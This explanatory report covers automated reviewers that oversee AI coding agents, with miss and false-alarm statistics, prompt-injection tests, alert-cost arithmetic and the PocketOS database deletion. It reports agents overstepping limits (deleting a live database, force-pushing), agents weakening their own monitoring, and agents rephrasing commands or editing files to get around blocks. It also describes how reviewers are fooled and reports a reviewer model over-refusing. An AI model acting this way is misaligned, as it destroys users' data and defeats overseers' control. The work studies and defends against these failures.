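If the first verdict is to block, the reviewer gets the same text again, but the final instruction now tells it to reason carefully before deciding. It checks the action against the rules for blocking, then against a short list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. It is also instructed to judge what a command would really do. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should assess the script's contents.

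Anthropic published these results for the two stages in March 2026. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer blocks, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

| Test set | Rate | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
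| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would stop 850 and the second would release all but 40 of them. That makes the system bearable to use, but the second stage also releases dangerous actions. About one in ten of the overeager actions got through only because the second stage released them.

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a reviewer model to recognise.

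### What the reviewer doesn't read

Before each review, Claude Code removes the agent's own messages and the outputs of its tools, so the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the reviewer because they could sway its decision. For example, an agent about to delete a shared database may have written that the database is definitely its own, and the reviewer might believe it. Anthropic also hides tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. Suppose a web page instructs the agent to upload the user's passwords to an outside site. The reviewer doesn't see the page, but it sees the upload and can check that the user never requested it.

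Anthropic also tested a reviewer that could read the agent's messages and the tool outputs, and it did worse on the overeager actions. A reviewer that could read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback of this design is that the reviewer often can't verify facts. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job 4812, the reviewer doesn't see the tool output showing that job 4812 belongs to the user. Anthropic has since restored a little of the missing context. When a command could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code itself checks for such changes and passes the result to the reviewer. The reviewer also reads the project's file of standing instructions.

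A separate detector scans tool outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. To succeed, an attacker therefore has to get past the detector or have the agent ignore the warning, and then make the agent propose an action that the reviewer accepts as authorised.

Agents that delegate work need further checks. A helper agent receives its instructions from the main agent, and those instructions would look like a user's request to a reviewer that sees only the helper. Auto mode reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's original words. It also reviews the helper's work at the end, in case something the helper read has hijacked it.

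### After a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If the user approves the action in question, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either threshold.

This limit matters because every new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If it had an independent 17% chance of missing each of five dangerous attempts, it would miss at least one about 61% of the time. Real attempts at the same goal are not independent, since a reviewer that blocks one attempt will probably block similar ones. But an agent that keeps rephrasing its command may eventually produce a version that the reviewer approves.

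Some sessions, such as a job that runs overnight from a script, have no user to ask. In the March design, Claude Code ended such a session when it reached a threshold. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This is convenient when the blocks are false positives, but it removes the limit in the sessions people are least likely to be watching.

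### Why most misses are mistakes about consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent tries to force-push, which replaces the code's shared history and can erase other people's work. The reviewer detects the force-push but treats the clean-up request as permission for it. It makes a similar mistake when it treats the user's approval of one action as approval of later ones like it.

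It is fairly easy to judge whether a request concerns the same subject as an action, but much harder to judge how far the permission extends. Someone who tells a travel assistant to "clear my calendar for the London trip" has agreed to some changes, but it's unclear whether those include cancelling a meeting with six guests. If the reviewer refused every doubtful case, users would go back to answering questions all day. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

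According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to clear a block must now name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch (one line of development in the code) that a force-push would overwrite. Telling the agent "you can force-push" isn't enough. Each approval covers one action unless the user makes clear that it should last.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

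OpenAI's Auto-review examines only Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in its workspace and run local commands. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, lists the usual triggers: a command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network request, an edit outside the permitted folders, some calls to outside apps, and a visit to a new website. Requests to operate a desktop application still go to the user.

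This reviewer gets more evidence than Anthropic's. It reads the user's messages, the progress updates that the agent shows the user, and the relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could find out who owns job 4812, though OpenAI says it rarely does such lookups. The extra evidence also creates risks, because instructions planted in the outputs or a misleading progress update from the agent could influence the reviewer's decision.

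Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, published OpenAI's own results a week after the release in April. They illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents working inside the company:

- 9,280 actions stayed in the sandbox and ran without review.
- The reviewer examined the other 720, which would all have interrupted a person under manual approval. It approved 713 and denied 7.
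- After 4 of the 7 denials, the agent continued by a safer route. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

Interruptions thus fell from 720 to 3. OpenAI considered 93% of the actions safe enough to skip review because of the sandbox, and the reviewer then spared users nearly all of the remaining questions. But the snapshot doesn't show whether any of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, so we can't tell from it how safe the result was.

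The researchers used synthetic cases to test the reviewer, since real traffic inside OpenAI contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions that would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. In tests with planted instructions, it denied 99.3% of cases involving three kinds of attack, including the theft of secrets. This rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also included destructive deletions and tampering, mostly because the reviewer classified the extra cases as too minor to block. The researchers often agreed with that classification, so part of the gap reflects disagreement about what counts as dangerous.

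Codex also limits repeated attempts by interrupting the agent after 3 consecutive denials, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews while the agent is responding to a single message. A user can override one denial for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

The largest gap is that Auto-review does not check actions allowed inside the sandbox. If the password backup from the folder-tidying experiment had been in Codex's workspace, its deletion would not have triggered a review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a defence against a model that strategically hides its aims, because such a model could do harm inside the sandbox or make a request that looks innocent. Testers at OpenAI also misled the reviewer into approving commands.

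### Later tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week project with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

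That figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied while making the changes. Apollo had withheld other attacks from Anthropic, and among those, the revised reviewer caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. If the earlier version had also missed 12% of these withheld attacks, the revised reviewer would have missed about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend well beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen.

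Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside testing company, to compare Claude Code with Codex. The company built 72 scenarios in which an agent encounters malicious instructions while working, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if the agent's actions would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, for example by leaking sensitive data or enabling fraud.

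| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Nearly every attack on the Claude models failed even without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop, although Anthropic presents the result as a success for it. The comparison is better evidence for OpenAI's approach, since attacks on Codex succeeded about 69% less often with Auto-review and its sandbox than when the agent had full access.

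The test may also have been biased, because Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. This may have favoured Claude, if its newer models inherited some resistance to what Opus 4.7 had learned to refuse, or OpenAI, if the attacks were tuned to a weakness in Claude. The test did not include either company's own browser safeguards, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

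The absence of any successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. A system that would fail in up to about 4% of similar scenarios could plausibly get a perfect score on these 72. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents, welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. One worry was malicious instructions in third-party software packages.

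### Harm in real sessions

To study ordinary work, which attack tests barely measure, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting records from a live database.

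Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic examined.

This is the most realistic of the published comparisons, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode was still optional at the time, and Anthropic had advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for work in which an agent can delete a live database. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if the number of harmful actions stayed the same.

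Frequent blocks don't necessarily mean that a reviewer is catching dangerous actions. At Gusto, a business software company, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a block by auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, treats this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But a reviewer with a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce a block in about 10% of sessions if each contained 26 actions for it to check, all of them harmless. One Gusto engineer did approve of the blocks, and others may well have agreed, but the 10% figure doesn't show whether the blocks were sensible.

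### When the request leaves the limits unstated

Miss rates are highest in tests of vague requests. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that coding agents given such requests tend to guess what the user wants and carry on. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, depending on the agent and model. A reviewer is most useful if it can stop the wrong guesses.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove old branches, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each request had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to touch, and the simulated system contained similar items that the agent had to leave alone.

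The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones. Many of these never reached the reviewer, because file edits inside the project skip review, and such edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project's list of files instead, which had the same effect. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can inspect and reverse them later, but that reasoning is weaker when a file controls a running system.

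Among the actions the reviewer examined, its miss rate was still 70.3%, and it blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions. It blocked a larger share of actions when requests concerned live systems, but was not much more accurate. Across all actions, the miss rate fell from 88.1% on low-risk systems to 74.7% on high-risk ones, while the false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the unauthorised actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Within the experiment's uncertainty, the reviewers blocked unauthorised actions no more often than authorised ones.

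Some of these were arguably not the reviewers' mistakes. In Ji and colleagues' vaguest requests, the user asks the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" rather than "my stale jobs". The answer key still permits cancelling only the user's own jobs, though Ji and colleagues describe it as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions in their test broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, so no reviewer could have known it.

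A cautious reviewer could still have blocked many of these actions. Anthropic's policy calls for that caution, instructing the reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The results show that the reviewer applies this principle inconsistently, but not that it would ignore a limit the user had stated.

Yang and colleagues tested that by adding a sentence to each request that stated the missing limits, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files from one project's development area. They submitted the same actions to the same reviewers again.

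| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | Harmless actions blocked, original request | Harmless actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, although making a reviewer stricter normally reduces one and increases the other. The agents also behaved better, proposing no unauthorised actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated. However, the researchers took the sentences stating the limits from the answer key, so every limit was correct and complete. Real users forget things, and the study didn't test partial or mistaken limits.

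Some of the remaining errors occurred because reviewers didn't receive tool outputs and so couldn't tell which job a number referred to. In a separate comparison using ten model settings, the miss rate for job cancellations was 60% when reviewers were given the user's limits but not the tool outputs, and 4% when they were given both. Without the limits, adding the outputs didn't reduce misses overall. Withholding outputs, as Anthropic does, therefore does more harm when the user's limits are clear, although this experiment didn't include planted instructions, which Anthropic's decision is meant to guard against.

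Codex's reviewer also approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. It rates how well the user has authorised an action separately from how risky the action is. In one round with the limits stated, it gave 30 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

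Using stronger reviewer models did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and the software treats a refusal as a block. Claude Opus 5.5 also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

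These studies put misses anywhere between 7% and 93%, but they measured different things.

| Test | Who ran it | Dangerous actions tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | Anthropic | Real overeager actions that people had noticed | 17% |
| Auto-review, April | OpenAI | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, before August | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Synthetic attacks in real sessions | 12%, then 7% |
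| Auto mode, April | Ji and colleagues | Wrong guesses about vague requests | 81.0%, or 70.3% of those reviewed |
| Auto mode and Auto-review, November | Yang and colleagues | Wrong guesses about vague requests | 54% and 93% |

A reviewer can tell from the action alone that an attempt to steal passwords is wrong, because it is wrong under almost any reading of the user's request. It can't do the same when an agent deletes a colleague's old file, because that looks exactly like deleting the user's own. The table doesn't show that auto mode became worse between March and April, or that it handles malicious attacks better than honest mistakes because it understands attackers better.

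The last row doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewer is better than OpenAI's either. Each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent, and Codex sends only some actions for review. The samples were also small and the verdicts unstable. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's reviewer three times on the same 24 unauthorised actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The Trajectory Labs results don't belong in the table because they count attacks that defeated the whole system, and an attack that the agent ignores never reaches the reviewer.

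The number of dangerous actions that get past a reviewer in a typical week also depends on how often agents propose them and how many take a route the reviewer doesn't check, so none of these rates is enough to predict it.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as a research preview for teams, running on models that Anthropic has since replaced. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Tests before the change included a comparison with 1,053 paid testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Its documentation in late November lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, for users with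 a recent version. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

OpenAI requires its staff to use Auto-review with Codex, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). In the ChatGPT desktop app, however, it still recommends that users start by approving requests themselves, and they have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. OpenAI revised Auto-review after two incidents in early October in which agents weakened the software that monitored them and no automatic check stopped either run. Auto-review now blocks attempts to disable that monitoring.

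Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call himself when an agent is changing production infrastructure.

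## False alarms and the arithmetic of rare events

The share of a reviewer's blocks that are mistakes depends on both its error rates and how often agents attempt something dangerous. If dangerous actions are rare enough, even a very accurate reviewer will produce mostly false alarms, because it checks far more harmless actions than dangerous ones.

### Five rates from one table

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a reviewer model checks them all. Suppose also that it has the error rates Anthropic published in March for the two stages of auto mode together, so it flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones.

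| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| Total | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

All five rates come from this table.

- False positive rate (harmless actions flagged): 400 / 99,900, or 0.4%.
- Miss rate (dangerous actions let through): 17 / 100, or 17%.
- Recall (dangerous actions caught): 83 / 100, or 83%. Recall and the miss rate always add up to 100%.
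- Precision (flagged actions that are in fact dangerous): 83 / 483, or about 17%. It matches the miss rate here only by coincidence.
- Base rate (the share of all actions that are dangerous): 100 / 100,000, or 0.1%.

The false positive rate is different from the share of alerts that are false, though people often confuse them. In the table, the first is 0.4% and the second is 83%. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from existing safety monitors concerned safe trajectories. They call this a high false-positive rate, but it is the share of alerts that are false, so it can't be compared with auto mode's 0.4%.

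Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The reviewer in the table classifies 99.58% of actions correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

The base rate also depends on who decides what counts as dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who judged the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45, so the share of risky actions was 30% for the first and 64% for the second. Turan chose mostly hard cases, and people would probably agree more often about ordinary work.

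### From error rates to precision

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N actions, the reviewer correctly flags N × b × r and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a dangerous action gets flagged into the chance that a flagged action is dangerous. The result depends on the base rate of dangerous actions but not on the total number of actions.

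| Check | Dangerous actions per 100,000 | Caught | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| Both stages | 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| Fast filter alone | 100 | 93 | 8,492 | 1% |

When dangerous actions become ten times rarer, the reviewer raises just as many false alarms but a tenth as many correct ones. About one action in 200 would have to be dangerous for half its flags to be correct.

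With 100 dangerous actions, raising recall from 83% to 100% would increase precision only from 17% to 20%, while halving the false positive rate would increase it to 29%.

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of how auto mode performs, because the base rates are invented and Anthropic measured false positives and misses on different sets of actions. The false positive rate also varies with the kind of work, and was far higher in Yang and colleagues' test of vague requests.

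### Errors over a whole session

A false positive rate of 0.4% per action can still mean that most long sessions include a false block. If a reviewer checks 200 harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 ≈ 55%

The average is only 0.8 false blocks per session, but they are spread over many sessions.

The errors may well not be independent, because a reviewer that wrongly blocks one command will probably block similar ones. Suppose the 200 actions consist of 50 groups of four similar commands, and the reviewer treats all four in a group alike. The average is still 0.8 false blocks per session, but they come in fours, so the chance that a session has any falls to about 18%.

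At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts included a block, whether correct or false. This doesn't contradict the 55%, because the sessions are different. Vorwerck reports that one Gusto engineer works in bursts of about twenty minutes, which may leave few actions to review. Gusto also sends its agents' calls to outside services through a separate system that inspects them and restricts what the agents can do, which may prevent some actions that auto mode would otherwise block. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since measuring the 0.4%.

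### When an interruption is worth it

A user may gladly put up with several needless questions to save a database, but so far a false alarm has counted the same as a missed danger. Whether to interrupt the user depends on four quantities: the chance p that the action is dangerous, the loss L if a dangerous action goes ahead, the burden c of the interruption, and the chance h that the user stops a dangerous action when asked.

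Without an interruption, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user always pays c, and still suffers the loss if they approve a dangerous action by mistake. The total is then c + p × (1 − h) × L. Interrupting is the cheaper choice when

c + p × (1 − h) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p > c / (L × h)

If an interruption costs $1 and a dangerous action would lose $500, interrupting a person who always responds correctly is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 0.2%. Real people are less reliable, and in an experiment by Anthropic, 13.6% of paid testers caught a dangerous command. At that rate (h = 0.136), the threshold rises to about 1.5%.

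If the software interrupts someone for every flag, precision can serve as p. Flags from both stages of auto mode together have a precision of 17%, well above either threshold. Flags from the fast filter alone have a precision of 1.1%, which makes them worth showing to an attentive person but not to a typical tester. The filter's 8,585 flags would cost $8,585 in interruptions. An attentive person would prevent $46,700 of losses, while someone who responded like the testers would prevent about $6,350.

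*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives a more general threshold for LookOut, a program that read email and offered to schedule meetings. Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to. The threshold is the probability of the user wanting the program to act at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. LookOut could also ask the user when this probability was in a middle range. Software that oversees an agent can similarly allow an action, ask the user about it or block it.

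A false alarm can lose users' trust as well as their time. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in proposed code. The researchers wanted the model to comment only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost of checking the comment plus the expected damage from a false alarm. In the $500 example, adding $4 of damage for each false alarm raises the threshold for a fully reliable person from 0.2% to about 1%. The researchers accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. That is easier to justify for code review, where people can still fix a missed bug later, than for an agent about to delete the only copy of something.

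The formula also treats h as fixed, though it may fall as the number of alerts rises. A designer who assumes perfect attention will set the threshold too low, and the extra alerts may then make people less attentive. Turan simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first 25 requests and then deteriorates. Sending the reviewer 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it in people, so the simulation shows that asking more questions can make a system less safe, but not how many questions are too many.

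### The base-rate argument

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

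Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, producing a million log records a day. With two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, 0.002% of the records would contain traces of an attempt. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions. Several published detectors at the time had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

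Axelsson acknowledged that the numbers of intrusions and log records were assumptions. No experiments had tested how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so Axelsson relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

Axelsson also pointed out that the result depends on how much activity counts as one event. Suppose the 100,000 agent actions make up 500 sessions of 200 actions each, and the 100 dangerous actions all fall in ten of those sessions. If errors are independent, the reviewer will almost certainly flag something in each of the ten, but also in about 270 of the 490 harmless sessions. Its precision drops from 17% when counted by action to less than 4% by session.

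Abbasi and colleagues have since applied this reasoning to detectors of hijacked agents. In the earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets, which is probably far more than a company would see. One detector they built rates a hijacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would still raise 12 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% it would raise about 250. At the 2% rate, the share of alerts that were correct was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were deliberately difficult.

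A better model can reduce false alarms, but not reliably. When Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of Llama 3.3, AlignmentCheck's false positive rate on AgentDojo fell from 17.3% to 3.8%, while recall barely changed. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would rise from about 10% to 32%. On AgentDrift, however, the Claude version flagged more harmless sessions than the Llama version, and its precision would be only about 5%.

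### Replies to the argument

Axelsson's arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a detector that makes one decision about each event and sends every alarm to a person, and designers can change both of those features.

A second stage works because it starts from a higher base rate. In the example with 100 dangerous actions, there are 999 harmless actions for every dangerous one. Among the actions that auto mode's fast filter flags, there are about 91 harmless actions for every dangerous one. The second stage keeps 89% of the dangerous actions it receives and only about 5% of the harmless ones, which leaves roughly five harmless actions for each dangerous one. It also lowers recall, because it drops the other 11% of the dangerous actions.

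The second stage must distinguish cases that the first could not. Raising the first detector's cutoff may not be enough. When Yan, Gao and colleagues sorted 510 alarms by the monitors' scores, true and false alarms were mixed throughout. They therefore trained a separate model to put the alarms most likely to be false first in the queue for human review. It did modestly better than chance, scoring 0.64 on a measure where random ordering would score between 0.39 and 0.58.

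Ranking can also replace the alarm. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied runs in which an agent leaves a task unfinished without reporting an error. If a detector caught 63% of these failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs, 25% of the runs it flagged would be real failures if one run in twenty failed, and 6% if one in a hundred did. They recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first. This suits later inspection, but a payment about to go through needs an immediate decision.

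Another reply is to group alerts. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel add up the value of telling the user about several messages and compare the total with the cost of a single, longer interruption. Suppose five actions each have a 0.5% chance of causing a $500 loss, and the user is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. Asking about one action is worth $0.34, which doesn't justify a $1 interruption. Asking about all five together is worth $1.70, which justifies a longer question that costs $1.50. But if the user has to approve the actions before they run, the agent must wait until the group is complete. The sum also assumes that the five cases are unrelated, and Horvitz and colleagues note that it overstates the benefit when several messages concern the same thing.

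Systems can also route alerts by severity. AWS recommends automated investigation for performance problems, human review for odd behaviour and immediate escalation for security threats. The threshold formula supports this. With a perfectly attentive person and a $1 interruption, a question is justified when the chance of danger is above 20% for a possible $5 loss, but above only 0.002% for a possible $50,000 loss. For someone as inattentive as the testers, the $5 loss is never worth an interruption. But software has to estimate the loss before it happens. It might have put the loss of the old backup in the folder-tidying experiment at $5, even though that backup held the only copy of the passwords.

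Sending alarms to the agent instead of the user changes the calculation most. Anthropic says that a false positive in auto mode "costs a single retry", because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. The 400 false blocks in the first table would then cause 400 retries but few interruptions. If a retry costs one cent and a block always prevents the $500 loss, blocking saves money on average whenever the chance of danger is above 0.002%.

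By that reckoning, the fast filter alone would be good enough, since about 1% of the actions it flags are dangerous. But it would wrongly block about 8.5% of harmless actions, and auto mode prompts the user after 20 blocks in a session. With both stages, it would take an average of about 5,000 reviewed actions for false blocks alone to reach that limit.

Some harmless actions also have no substitute. If an agent has to restart one particular server, it may only be able to reword its request. The reviewer will probably refuse the reworded requests for the same reason, and after three refusals in a row the user is interrupted anyway.

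## Alerts that reach a person in time to act

Once software decides to interrupt a person about an action already under way, the alert can prevent harm only if

t(detect) + t(deliver) + t(read) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(harm)

The left-hand side adds up the time it takes the software to detect the problem and send a message, the person to read it and decide, and the stop command to take effect. The right-hand side is the time from the start of the action until nobody can prevent or reverse the damage. One slow step can use up all the available time. Flagging a suspicious payment within half a second helps little if the user doesn't see the message until the payment is final.

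### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that belonged to the live system.

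Abdelwahab explains the deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account by PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer. The token covered everything in the customer's account, so Railway's software accepted the deletion request as it would from any authorised program. The deletion took about nine seconds. It also erased the backups PocketOS relied on, which were in the same volume.

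In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people took a median of 16.3 to 38.6 seconds to judge approval requests, depending on what the screen showed them. They were already at the screen, so these times cover only reading and deciding. A quick person might read and decide in nine seconds, but would also have to see the alert immediately and stop the deletion before it finished. An alert that didn't pause the deletion could not realistically have saved the database.

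Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reacted quickly. According to his post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Railway's chief executive heard about the deletion within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken only nine seconds. Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, already gave them 48 hours to reverse deleting a volume, but its API, the interface for programs, erased volumes immediately. If the 48 hours had applied to the API too, there would have been ample time to reverse the deletion.

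Railway eventually recovered the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible, and the most recent backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Car rental firms had to deal with customers whose reservations were missing, and restoring the database later could not undo that disruption.

### What happens if nobody answers

Designers can give people time to act by sending alerts faster. They can also change what the software does while it waits for a reply, including if none comes.

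| Design | If nobody responds | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the action for approval | The action doesn't run | The harm would be quick and final | Waiting is costly, or the person approves by mistake |
| Delay the action and allow cancellation | The action runs when the delay ends | The action isn't urgent and someone will notice it | Nobody notices, or other work depends on the action |
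| Offer an undo | The change stays | The software controls everything that changed | Money or information has already gone elsewhere |
| Send a notice afterwards | The change stays | A person can cheaply correct the result | The harm is already final |
| Pause the session | The agent waits | Harm builds up over several actions | A single action does all the damage |
| End the session | The task remains unfinished | Nobody is available and continuing is risky | Stopping halfway causes harm of its own |

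A hold removes the deadline, because the action can't do any harm until someone approves it. With a hold at PocketOS, a reviewer could have responded in 39 seconds or the next morning. Crane complained that Railway's API had no confirmation step. But automated scripts also use that API to manage software, often with no person present, and a hold would have stopped them too.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a changelog entry from 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab describes the company's general approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But users who do want a volume deleted also have to wait. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous user complained of being unable to reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards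 a storage limit.

A delay also protects people only if they find out in time to act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In the reports that showed when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Most of the unnoticed cases came from security researchers who demonstrated silent theft of passwords or keys. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since users can't report what they haven't seen.

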